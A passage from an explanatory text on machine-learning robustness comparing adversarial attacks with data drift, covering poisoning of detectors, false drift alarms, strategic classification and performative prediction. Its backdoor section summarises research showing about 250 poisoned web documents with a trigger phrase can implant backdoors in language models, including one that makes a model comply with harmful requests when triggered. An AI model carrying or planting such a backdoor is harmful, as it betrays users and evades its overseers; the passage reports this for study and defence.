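With s = 0.1 and p = 99%, the guaranteed distance is about 0.23, the same as the earlier calculation gave for the distance to the nearest error of an ordinary model with a flat boundary. The vote cannot change within this distance, whatever the shape of the model's boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote.

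The guarantee covers only a small distance, and it requires running the model on many noisy copies of the input because engineers have to estimate p from a sample. If the model gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, they can be 95% confident that p is at least 99.7%, which guarantees a distance of about 0.27. More noise would extend this distance, but the model would then have to recognise noisier images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.15, and it classified only 77.5% of new noisy images correctly, whereas an ordinary network classified 95% of clean ones.

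For a large photograph, a distance of 0.27 is a very small change. Changing all 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255 produces a change of length 1.5, and a printed sign or striped panel alters a whole region of the image by much more than that. Guarantees also exist for attacks confined to a small patch of the image, and Burbano and colleagues suggest extending these to signs as future work.

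## How the damage from an attack differs from the damage from drift

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 fraudulent payments of $100 each a day, and its classifier normally catches 90% of them. If thieves change their habits for reasons of their own and detection drifts down to 80%, the classifier misses another 100 frauds a day, which costs the bank an extra $10,000. Suppose instead that detection of ordinary fraud stays at 90%, but an attacker gets 200 crafted payments of $1,000 each past the classifier a day, which costs the bank an extra $200,000.

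| | Missed frauds | Accuracy lost (points) | Daily fraud losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Drift | 200 | 0.1 | $20,000 |
| Attack | 300 | 0.2 | $210,000 |

The attack does twice as much damage as the drift when measured by accuracy, but twenty times as much when measured in money. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because a missed $1,000 theft and a missed $100 theft each count as one error. If the bank uses the money lost as its loss function, the average loss per payment rises from 10 cents to 20 cents under drift and to $2.10 under attack.

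An error caused by drift costs about as much as a typical fraud, because nothing selects for the expensive errors. An attacker will usually pick the largest amount he expects to pass. Drift can still cost more in total if it lasts longer. A year of unnoticed drift at this rate costs $3.65 million, about as much as 18 days of the attack.

### Which inputs fail, and how often

Drift affects everyone whose inputs have changed in the same way. If the classifier misjudges payments from a new shopping app, it does so for all the app's customers, and a breakdown of errors by type of payment may reveal the problem. An attack doesn't change how the model classifies other people's payments. The attacker can also start from an input that the model classifies correctly and with confidence, even if the model handled that type of input well in testing, because a change aligned with the model's weights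 moves its score much further than a random change of the same size.

An attacker can also repeat a success. Suppose a new combination of shop, amount and time of day has a 2% chance of getting past the classifier. An attacker who tries a new combination for every theft needs about 10,000 attempts for 200 successes. If he instead reuses the first combination that works, which takes about 50 attempts on average to find, he needs only about 250 in total, provided the model stays the same. In practice he also needs fresh cards, because a theft changes the card's history. Errors caused by drift recur too, but only as often as customers happen to make the payments that the model misclassifies.

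### Whether other models fail too

Switching to another model of similar quality does little against an ordinary shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The 78 models with standard training all followed the straight line that Recht and colleagues had found between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on their new photographs. The fit was nearly as good for ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, where accuracy on the original test set explained 95% of the variation between models.

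Inputs selected to defeat one model behave differently, because accuracy on them can rise quickly as models improve. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 also scored close to the 0.5% expected by chance with 200 classes. Among better models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues describe a similar case in language. When researchers published Swag, a test of common sense filtered to defeat existing models, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

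Those tests only selected difficult inputs, whereas an attacker can also alter inputs. Attacks prepared on a substitute model often also work on the real one, so a bank can't count on a second model of a different design to stop every attack that gets past the first, though it may stop some.

### After a fix

Engineers can often repair the damage from drift by retraining the model on recent data. A bank's customers may change their habits again, but not because the bank retrained its model. An attacker, however, responds to the repair. In the experiment with scratched camera lenses, the attack was almost as strong after retraining once the researchers had optimised the scratches again.

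The bank's losses then depend on which side works faster. Suppose the bank gets the labels that reveal a problem after seven days and can repair the classifier as soon as they arrive. The drift in the example causes $70,000 in extra losses and then stops. If the attacker needs three days after each repair to find another combination that works, he steals on seven days out of every ten, and the bank loses an average of $140,000 a day for as long as he continues.

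### Whether resistance to attacks protects against drift

It would be convenient if one defence worked against both causes. To test this, Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from general quality. A model that falls from 90% to 76% under a shift still beats one that falls from 80% to 75%, although it has lost far more. They therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

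where acc₁ is the model's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that is typical of ordinary models with ordinary accuracy x. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, a model with 76% accuracy should score about 64% on the new photographs. If it scores 66%, its effective robustness is about 2 points.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to gradient attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on the new photographs. In 2020, resistance to attacks was therefore practically no help in predicting how a model would cope with newly collected photographs. For robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions, the correlation was 0.24. Training on much more data helped more consistently, but the gains were small. In the best case, a network that also learned from 300 million other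 images lost 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

Some shifts were exceptions. In one test, researchers took neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to a person and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. This makes sense because picking the worst frame for each model is much like an attack in which the attacker can choose only among real frames. But adversarial training had also lowered the models' general accuracy. On the worst frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than the ordinary version, so a user would still have been better off with the ordinary one. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model did better on both effective robustness and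 accuracy, scoring 5.7 points higher in accuracy than its ordinary counterpart.

More recent evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which engineers take a model trained on a large general dataset and train it further for a particular task. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned 231 image classifiers by seven methods and tested them repeatedly during training (*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, 2025). On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, several methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, even though the attack could change each pixel by only one brightness level out of 255.

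To test ordinary shift, Li and colleagues trained models on images in one style, such as photographs or clip art, and tested them on other styles. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary accuracy, levelled off, and declined slightly at the end. Engineers who monitored only these two measures would have had no reason to stop training at step 400, and the model would have lost more than half of its resistance to attack as training continued.

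The choice of method also affected the two kinds of robustness differently. Updating every parameter gave the best average accuracy on unfamiliar styles, 73%, compared with 61% for updating only the last layer. But on two of the five image collections in the attack tests, updating every parameter gave a balance between accuracy and resistance to attack that was about 20% worse than the average method's. Li and colleagues recommend considering the two kinds of robustness separately. The two tests used different images, which could explain part of the contrast. None of the models had adversarial training, so the study doesn't show how that defence would affect performance under ordinary shift.

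### What preparing for the worst case costs

A defence against attacks can reduce performance on days when nobody attacks. Suppose the attacker in the bank example evades the classifier by using types of shop that it rates as low-risk. The bank could retrain the classifier without any information about the shop. If this stops the attack completely but reduces detection of ordinary fraud from 90% to 85%, the additional missed fraud costs $5,000 a day. The bank saves money only if it would otherwise suffer the $200,000 attack on more than one day in 40, or about nine days a year.

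Adversarial training can make a model rely more on shortcuts. Suppose, for example, that a linear model has to tell waterbirds (+1) from landbirds (−1) using one number that describes the bird and another that describes the background. In the training photographs, waterbirds are always on water and landbirds always on land, so both numbers equal the label. A model that uses only the bird has weights (1, 0), and a model that averages the two numbers has weights (½, ½). Both models are always right on the training photographs.

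An attacker who can make a change of total length ε can move the score by ε times the length of the weight vector. That is ε for the model that uses only the bird, and √(¼ + ¼) × ε, or about 0.71ε, for the model that averages the bird and the background. Training against this attacker therefore favours the averaging model, because the attacker has to split the change between two numbers. But when a waterbird stands on land, the averaging model's score is ½ − ½ = 0, so its prediction is a guess.

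The result depends on what the attacker can change. If he can change each number by up to ε, he can move the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights. That is ε for both models, so training against him gives no reason to use the background. It does give a reason if the background number has a larger scale. If that number is 3 for water and −3 for land, weights of ½ and ⅙ give the same scores as before, but the attacker can move them by only ⅔ε.

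Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived the general version of this effect for linear regression. They also compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models with normally trained ones. On images with added noise or blur, which affect object and background alike, both groups kept about the same share of their standard accuracy. On ObjectNet, where objects appear in unusual settings, the adversarially trained models kept a smaller share. They therefore seem to lose more accuracy there because they rely on the setting, rather than because they are generally weaker under shift.

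Tests with swapped backgrounds support this. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird images pasted onto photographs of land or water, 95% of the training images have a matching background. Moayeri and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when the background did not match. It fell more than an ordinary model's in all ten models trained against attacks that limit the total size of the change to an image, and in six of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. In another test, placing objects on backgrounds from random other classes reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.7% and an adversarially trained one's by 18.9%.

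Adversarial training increases reliance on shortcuts only in some cases. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers with one reliable feature and one shortcut. Training on altered inputs made the classifier worse under shift when the shortcut was easier to learn than the reliable feature and nearly always agreed with the label. But when the change to each feature was limited, this training could improve performance under shift if the shortcut agreed with the label less often or if the reliable feature was easier to learn.

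A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the reliable feature averages 1 in the direction of the label. The shortcut also has an average size of 1 but points the right way in only 70% of cases, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in that direction. An attacker who shifts both by 0.1 removes 10% of the reliable feature's signal and 25% of the shortcut's, so training against this attack pushes the model towards the reliable feature. If the shortcut instead has an average size of 2 and points the right way in 95% of cases, it averages 1.8. The same attack then removes less than 6% of the shortcut's signal, and training pushes the model towards the shortcut.

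Wang and colleagues confirmed their results only on artificial data with two features, and they note that the ease of learning each feature is hard to measure in real data. An engineer therefore can't yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm a particular image classifier under shift.

The same tension arises when engineers prepare for the worst shift in general, without a particular attacker in mind. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution within a distance r of the training data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, proved a bound on the model's excess loss under the shift that actually occurs, meaning its loss beyond that of the best model for the new distribution. If the shift has size d, the bound amounts to

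excess loss ≤ L × max(d − r, 0) + C(r) + constant,

where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data move. The first term shrinks as r grows, because the model has prepared for more of the shift. C(r) is a penalty for caution, and it keeps growing.

For example, suppose L = 1, C(r) = r²/4 and the real shift has size 2. Without the constant, the bound is 2 with no protection, 1 with r = 2 and 4 with r = 4. If no shift occurs, the bound is 0 with no protection but still 1 with r = 2. The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, not a prediction of it, but it shows why protecting against shifts that never happen can increase the loss.

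Their comparison also suggests that the two causes may need different methods. Distributionally robust optimisation does better when engineers know how large the shift will be but not its direction. This resembles defending against an attacker who can change the data only by a known amount. When engineers know the direction but badly underestimate the size, as a shop might before an unusually busy December, robust satisficing can do better. It sets an acceptable loss and limits how quickly the loss can rise above that level as the data move away from the training distribution.

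### When an attack meets a model that has drifted

Drift and attack together can also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a malware detector gives malicious apps scores that follow a normal curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and flags every app with a score above 0. It catches 99.9% of them. If drift lowers every score by 1, it catches 97.7%, a loss of about 2 points, and an attack that lowers every score by 1 has the same effect. Together they lower the mean to 1, and the detector catches only 84.1%, a loss of about 16 points. Drift alone barely lowers accuracy because most apps stay above the threshold, but it moves many of them close enough that a small alteration lets them evade detection.

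*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a long-term study of Android malware, proposes a mechanism of this kind. It covers apps from 2008 to 2020, including about 78,000 that researchers ran on real phones and 64,000 they ran on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The study uses seven model families: random forests, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and four types of neural network. Some models received 166 static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and others received 288 dynamic features, which count the app's calls to the operating system as it runs.

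The study compares three training schedules. In the first, a model is trained and tested on apps from the same year. In the second, it is trained on one year and tested on apps from later years without being updated. In the third, its training data grow to include all earlier years. For the attacks, the researchers trained a simple logistic regression model as a substitute, altered a few features of each app to fool it, and passed the altered features to the seven target models.

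They define lost robustness as the fall in accuracy under attack compared with the same-year result. The table gives the rank correlation between lost robustness and the age gap between training and test data, for models without updates under the fast gradient sign attack. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every longer gap came with a larger loss. The accuracies are also for models without updates. Attack success is the share of correct answers that the attack changed.

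| Features | Correlation with age gap | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success, no updates | Attack success, growing training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 0.76 | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Static, phone | 0.69 | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 23.6% |
| Dynamic, emulator | 0.68 | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Dynamic, phone | 0.56 | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

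These correlations don't by themselves show that older models are easier to attack. Accuracy under attack falls whenever ordinary accuracy falls, so lost robustness includes the ordinary effects of age. With dynamic features, the attack lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, while lost robustness averaged 17 to 18 points, so nearly all of that loss must come from drift. The evidence for compounding comes from the static features, where accuracy under attack often fell faster than ordinary accuracy, especially for models trained on the earliest years.

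The correlations also rest on few data points. The reported p-values, from 0.003 to 0.046, are what 13 points would give, presumably one for each gap from 0 to 12 years. Only models trained on the earliest apps can have the longest gaps, so the effect of a long gap is hard to separate from the effect of an early training year.

The Android study concludes that growing the training data reduces attack success, but its average attack success rates are higher with the growing data in all four cases. With static features, retraining did raise accuracy under attack, from 49.8% to 56.3% on the emulator and from 59.6% to 61.5% on phones. With dynamic features, it lowered even accuracy without an attack, by 14 points on the emulator and 9 on phones. The published averages also don't fit together exactly. If the attack changed 22.2% of correct answers, accuracy should have fallen from 80.7% to about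 63%, not 49.8%. The small increases in attack success may therefore mean little, but the figures don't support the claim of a reduction.

The attacks were limited. The researchers changed lists of features without building altered apps, so some of the lists may not correspond to any app that installs and still does harm. An attacker who designed changes for the target model might succeed more often than one who relied on logistic regression. The researchers also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the best direction from random trial changes. Permissions must be present or absent, and counts must be whole numbers. The step that enforced these rules removed all of SPSA's changes to static features and most of its changes to dynamic features on the emulator, so its success rate of zero is not evidence that the models were robust.

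Network intrusion detectors, which look for malicious traffic, allow tests with more realistic changes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attackers still can't evade these detectors in practice, especially when the detectors are dynamic rather than fixed. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, altered real malicious packets from an organisation with more than 300 computers. Their attacker cannot see the detector and does not know that drift has weakened it. They compared altered and unaltered malicious traffic on 48 detectors, in one case over 8 days and in another over 4 years.

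Altering malicious traffic lowered the detection rate further under drift, but some alterations worked against the attacker. *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* treats the combined effect as an open problem. An alteration could backfire, for example, if drift has already lowered the traffic's score below the detector's threshold. That traffic would have passed unaltered, so a blind change can't help the attacker and may push the score back above the threshold.

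## How attackers and users change the data a model is retrained on

Retraining corrects for drift because the model learns whatever patterns are in its newest examples. Anyone who can add to those examples therefore has some influence over the next model.

The bank's fraud classifier is part of a loop. Payments arrive, the bank labels some of them as fraudulent or genuine, engineers update the model on those payments, and the new model's decisions affect which payments people attempt next. An attacker can take part in this loop without breaking into the bank's computers. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes such an attacker as able to add data but not to change existing data.

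The labels can be wrong even if nobody tries to corrupt them. Suppose 10% of payments at one type of shop are fraudulent, but the thefts are so small that cardholders report only 40% of them. The bank's records then show a fraud rate of 4%. If the bank blocks payments with an estimated risk above 5%, a model retrained on these records lets through all payments at these shops, and thieves who discover this will send more fraudulent ones. Blocking can distort the records too, because the bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was genuine.

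### Dragging a running mean

An attacker can gradually raise the limit of a detector that learns from the payments it accepts. Suppose a very simple detector keeps a running mean of recently accepted payments and accepts any new payment up to 3 standard deviations above that mean. Amounts are scaled so that genuine payments have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector updates only the mean. If the attacker sends payments exactly at the limit, each one raises the mean slightly, which raises the limit, so the next payment can be a little larger.

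If a share c of the accepted data always sits at the limit, and genuine payments make up the rest, the mean settles at the value m for which

m = (1 − c) × 0 + c × (m + 3), so m = 3c / (1 − c).

If the attacker supplies 10% of the data (c = 10%), the mean settles 0.33 standard deviations too high, and the detector accepts payments up to 3.33. With c = 50%, the mean settles 3 too high and the limit rises to 6. If the attacker had kept sending payments at the original limit of 3, the mean would have settled only 0.3 too high with c = 10% and 1.5 too high with c = 50%. Raising the payments as the limit rises therefore makes little difference for an attacker with a small share of the data, but doubles the shift in the mean for one who supplies half of it.

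The limit settles at 3/(1 − c), where c is the attacker's share of the accepted data. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a payment of 4 therefore needs to supply a quarter of that data. With 10%, the limit settles at about 3.33, so the attacker will not succeed however long the attack continues.

Kloft and Laskov proved the general version of this result. Their detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of the mean, in any number of dimensions. An attacker who supplies a share ν of the data can move the mean by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii on average. The proof assumes that the attacker always knows the current mean and that the detector never rejects genuine data.

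The assumption about genuine data fails if the mean moves far enough. Suppose the detector also rejects payments more than 3 standard deviations below the mean. Once the mean is 3 too high, it rejects every payment below 0, which is half of the genuine ones. An attacker who sends half of all payments then supplies two thirds of the accepted ones, and the mean keeps rising. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that returns to a safe state and stops updating once it rejects more than a share α of genuine data. The attacker can then move the mean by at most

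(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

radii on average. With ν = 10% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii, barely more than the 0.111 of the simpler formula.

How easily a detector can be poisoned also depends on how much past data it keeps. Suppose it starts with n genuine points and the attacker supplies every point after that. If the detector keeps every point, moving the mean by D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) malicious points. If it keeps only n points, replacing an old or average point with each new one, the same shift takes about nD. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is about 19,000 points against 3,000. But a detector that keeps every point is also slower to follow drift in honest customers' habits.

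Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on web requests recorded at a German research institute, together with 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the detector's limit. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to make the detector accept them. In a simulation of an attack predicted to need 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. That much traffic would be expensive to generate on a busy website, but probably not on a small one. The prediction could be this accurate because the detector is simple enough to analyse exactly, and a formula for a large neural network is unlikely to be as reliable.

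### Backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model worse in general. If an attacker causes a tenth of the payments used for retraining to be mislabeled, the new model may make more mistakes on all kinds of payments, and a test on clean data will show this. Other poisoning adds a backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance intact. For example, an attacker could train the fraud classifier to approve any payment with a specific odd combination of shop and amount that occurs in one ordinary payment in 100,000. This backdoor can change accuracy on ordinary payments by at most 0.001 percentage points, and a test set of 10,000 payments will probably not contain the combination.

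Language models are exposed to backdoors because companies train them on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, including some from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words and word fragments).

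The researchers aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every size of model, but 100 documents did not work. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text.

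Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack's success had depended on this percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model as thoroughly as 250 poisoned the smallest.

Another experiment used a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, even when their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the stage most like the retraining of a deployed model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples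 the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the attacker needs the same number of documents but has more training text in which to insert them. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so placing 250 documents somewhere on the web does not seem difficult. It is less certain that those documents would reach the model, since companies filter their data.

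The team also did not test whether these backdoors would survive the further training that companies give a model before release, to make it helpful and to stop it from complying with harmful requests. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had inserted the poisoned examples. Producing gibberish and changing language are also simple behaviours, and an attacker who wanted a model to take harmful actions only in certain situations might need more documents. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 documents to much larger models is an extrapolation.

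### False drift

Many systems are retrained when a drift detector triggers an update, rather than on a fixed schedule. A drift detector is a program that monitors the incoming data or the model's errors for large enough changes. Besides corrupting the training data, an attacker can therefore cause an update the model doesn't need or delay one it does.

Suppose the fraud classifier is normally wrong on 5% of labelled payments, and the drift detector calls for an update when this rises above 8%. If every payment the attacker contributes counts as an error, he can cause a false alarm by supplying only about 3.2% of the labelled payments. He needs far more to suppress a real alarm. If honest customers have changed their habits and the error rate on their payments has risen to 12%, he has to supply a third of the labelled payments, all of them payments that the old model classifies correctly,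 to keep the overall rate at 8%.

An unnecessary update is harmful because the model learns from the data that triggered the alarm, including the attacker's. Korycki and Krawczyk, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), point out that false drift also wastes experts' time. Systems that can obtain only a few labels often request them for the inputs that look most novel. If the bank's investigators can check 100 payments a day and 60 of those selected are decoys, only 40 checks remain for everything else, even if they recognise every decoy.

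The paper divides the attacks into two types. An attacker can scatter individual false examples through the data, which slows or distorts the model's adaptation to a real change. Or the attacker can inject groups of examples that together look like a new pattern, which can set off a false alarm or hide a real change.

To test both types of attack, Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. Half were artificial, and the rest included sensor readings and records of network attacks. For scattered attacks, they mislabeled between 5% and 25% of examples, chosen at random. For coherent attacks, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. They compared their new drift detector with five existing ones, using each to trigger updates to the same kind of decision tree. The new detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct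 recent data. It signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes, and it gives less weight to examples that seem corrupted.

With 5% or 10% wrong labels, all the systems performed acceptably. At higher levels, those with existing detectors often came close to random guessing, while the system with the new detector had no sharp drop in performance on any stream, even at 25%. The new detector also had the best robustness score on all 12 streams under both types of attack. Its score averaged 0.82 under scattered attacks and 0.75 under coherent ones, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best existing detector. The paper defines this score as the share of performance lost but treats higher values as better, so the figures presumably give the share each system kept.

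The paper reports that under coherent attacks, every existing detector ended up worse than random guessing because the decision tree had adapted to the injected data. This is surprising, since the attacks injected only 25,000 examples (100 patterns of 250), at most 2.5% of any stream, and a tree that keeps adapting should have been able to recover between attacks. It would be good for another team to repeat the experiment.

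The attacks were also not designed to defeat any particular detector. Randomly chosen wrong labels look much like ordinary labelling mistakes, which Korycki and Krawczyk themselves distinguish from attacks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that existing detectors are fragile than that the new one would withstand an attacker who adapts to it, for example by keeping changes too small for it to detect.

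### Adapting within the rules

Law-abiding people also change their behaviour in response to a model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which studies have found to be highly correlated with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The paper calls this gaming, meaning methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give somebody an unintended advantage.

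*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already used game theory to study open conflict, treating spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. As Kloft and Laskov describe it, each side has its own costs. The spammer works out the best way to alter his message, and the filter's designers then adjust the filter to account for that alteration. The analysis was so complex that it covered only one move by each side. Hardt and colleagues class this work with zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They argue that such games do not suit college admissions, because both sides benefit when a good student gets into a good college.

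In their own game, the designers publish a classifier f, and each person then decides whether to change his features. Someone with features x moves to whichever features y give the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. The designers want f to give the right answer for the person's original features, after he has made his move.

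Suppose that ten families own each number of books from 0 to 199, and that a child is suited to the school only if the family originally owned at least 100, and always is in that case. Parents will buy up to 40 books to get a place. If the school requires 100 books, every family with 60 to 99 buys enough to qualify, and the school wrongly admits 400 children. If it requires 140, families that started with 100 to 139 buy enough, and those that started with fewer give up because they would need more than 40. The school then makes no mistakes, but 400 families with suitable children have had to buy books for no educational purpose.

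Raising the requirement works here because the cost of reaching it depends only on how many books a family starts with. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for a broad class of such cost functions, but proved that for cost functions in general, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even the weaker goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve can take an impractically long time, unless a standard assumption about computational hardness is false.

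Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate of how hard it was for spammers to change their reviews was inaccurate. The spammers were breaking the rules, so the test supports using the method to defend against manipulation at least as much as it supports using it with the parents in the school example.

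Gaming falls between drift and manipulation. Parents who buy books to meet a school's admission requirement are responding to the model, but they break no rule. Some hope to get an unsuitable child accepted, while others only want the model to accept a suitable one. If the school requires 140 books, even a family with a suitable child and 120 books has to buy 20 more. Loan applicants who all start wearing Oxford shoes have the same mix of motives.

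Gaming looks like concept shift in the data. Before the school announced its rule, all 1,000 families with at least 100 books had suitable children. If the school requires 100 books, 1,400 families have that many, and only 71% of them have suitable children. If a family instead starts reading together, and the child's prospects improve as much as the number of books suggests, the relation between books and success stays the same and the school makes no mistake.

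### When a model's decisions change the data

Suppose the school does not foresee this and simply retrains each year. It first requires 100 books. Most pupils whose families own exactly 100 turn out to be unsuited, while those whose families own more do well, so the next year it requires 101. Parents then buy enough books to reach 101, and the requirement rises by one book a year until it reaches 120. By then, 410 families own exactly 120 books, and 210 of them have suitable children. Admitting this group is right slightly more often than wrong, so the school keeps its rule and admits the other 200 children each year, although a requirement of 140 would prevent every mistake.

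Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of such situations, in which a model affects the data it will later meet. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. Retraining then means choosing

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ),

where Z is a pair of features and outcome. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would give the same model again. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is judged on the data that it produces itself. The school's requirement of 120 is stable but not optimal. The requirement of 140 is both, but a school that starts at 100 and retrains each year never gets there.

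A model can change the data it is retrained on even when nobody is trying to influence it. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a small model from their paper, suppose 70% of a group of borrowers default when the bank predicts a 50% risk, and each additional point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to the default rate. The first retrained model predicts 70%, which raises the default rate to 74%. The next predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%, where the bank's forecast looks perfectly accurate.

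The optimal prediction in this example is 83.3%, which overstates the 76.7% default rate it produces. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because pushing more borrowers into default makes their outcomes easier to predict. A bank that minimised its prediction error in this way would harm its borrowers.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges quickly to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model does not change the data too much. In the lending example, each retraining cuts the remaining distance to the stable point by four fifths. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under the same conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together, provided that the loss cannot change too abruptly. The school's loss counts yes-or-no mistakes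 and does not meet these requirements, so its retraining can stop far from the optimum.

Later work shows that a stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods that seek a stable point converge to the model with the highest loss on its own data. Stability is nevertheless easy to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a model that keeps updating on new data will become stable if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a modified retraining method that prevents large jumps between updates. This might steady a system that keeps overcorrecting, but it would not help the school, which is already moving by only one book a year.

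Strategic classification is a special case of this theory. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the general theory can be applied without knowing what people want or the money or effort a change takes, because it instead assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model. It also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. This is true of parents who buy exactly as many books as the current rule demands, but not of a thief who remembers which payments got through last month. The proof that retraining converges does not cover the thief, because his next attempt depends on what he has learned as well as on the current model.

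## Detecting a shift in the stream of inputs

Fraud labels arrive about a week late, so a bank's engineers can monitor the inputs while they wait. The usual method is a two-sample test, which checks statistically whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The monitor compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

### The reference set and the window

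Engineers first choose a reference set that represents normal conditions. Held-out data are safer than training data, because many monitors use the model's own outputs, and a model tends to be more confident on examples it was trained on. A hospital that buys a commercial model usually can't get the training data. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) suggests using data from the hospital's own early months with the model, provided that the model performed as expected then.

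The reference set also has to cover regular cycles. People buy different things on Saturdays than on working days, so a bank that compared every day's transactions with transactions from Tuesdays would get a false alarm each weekend.

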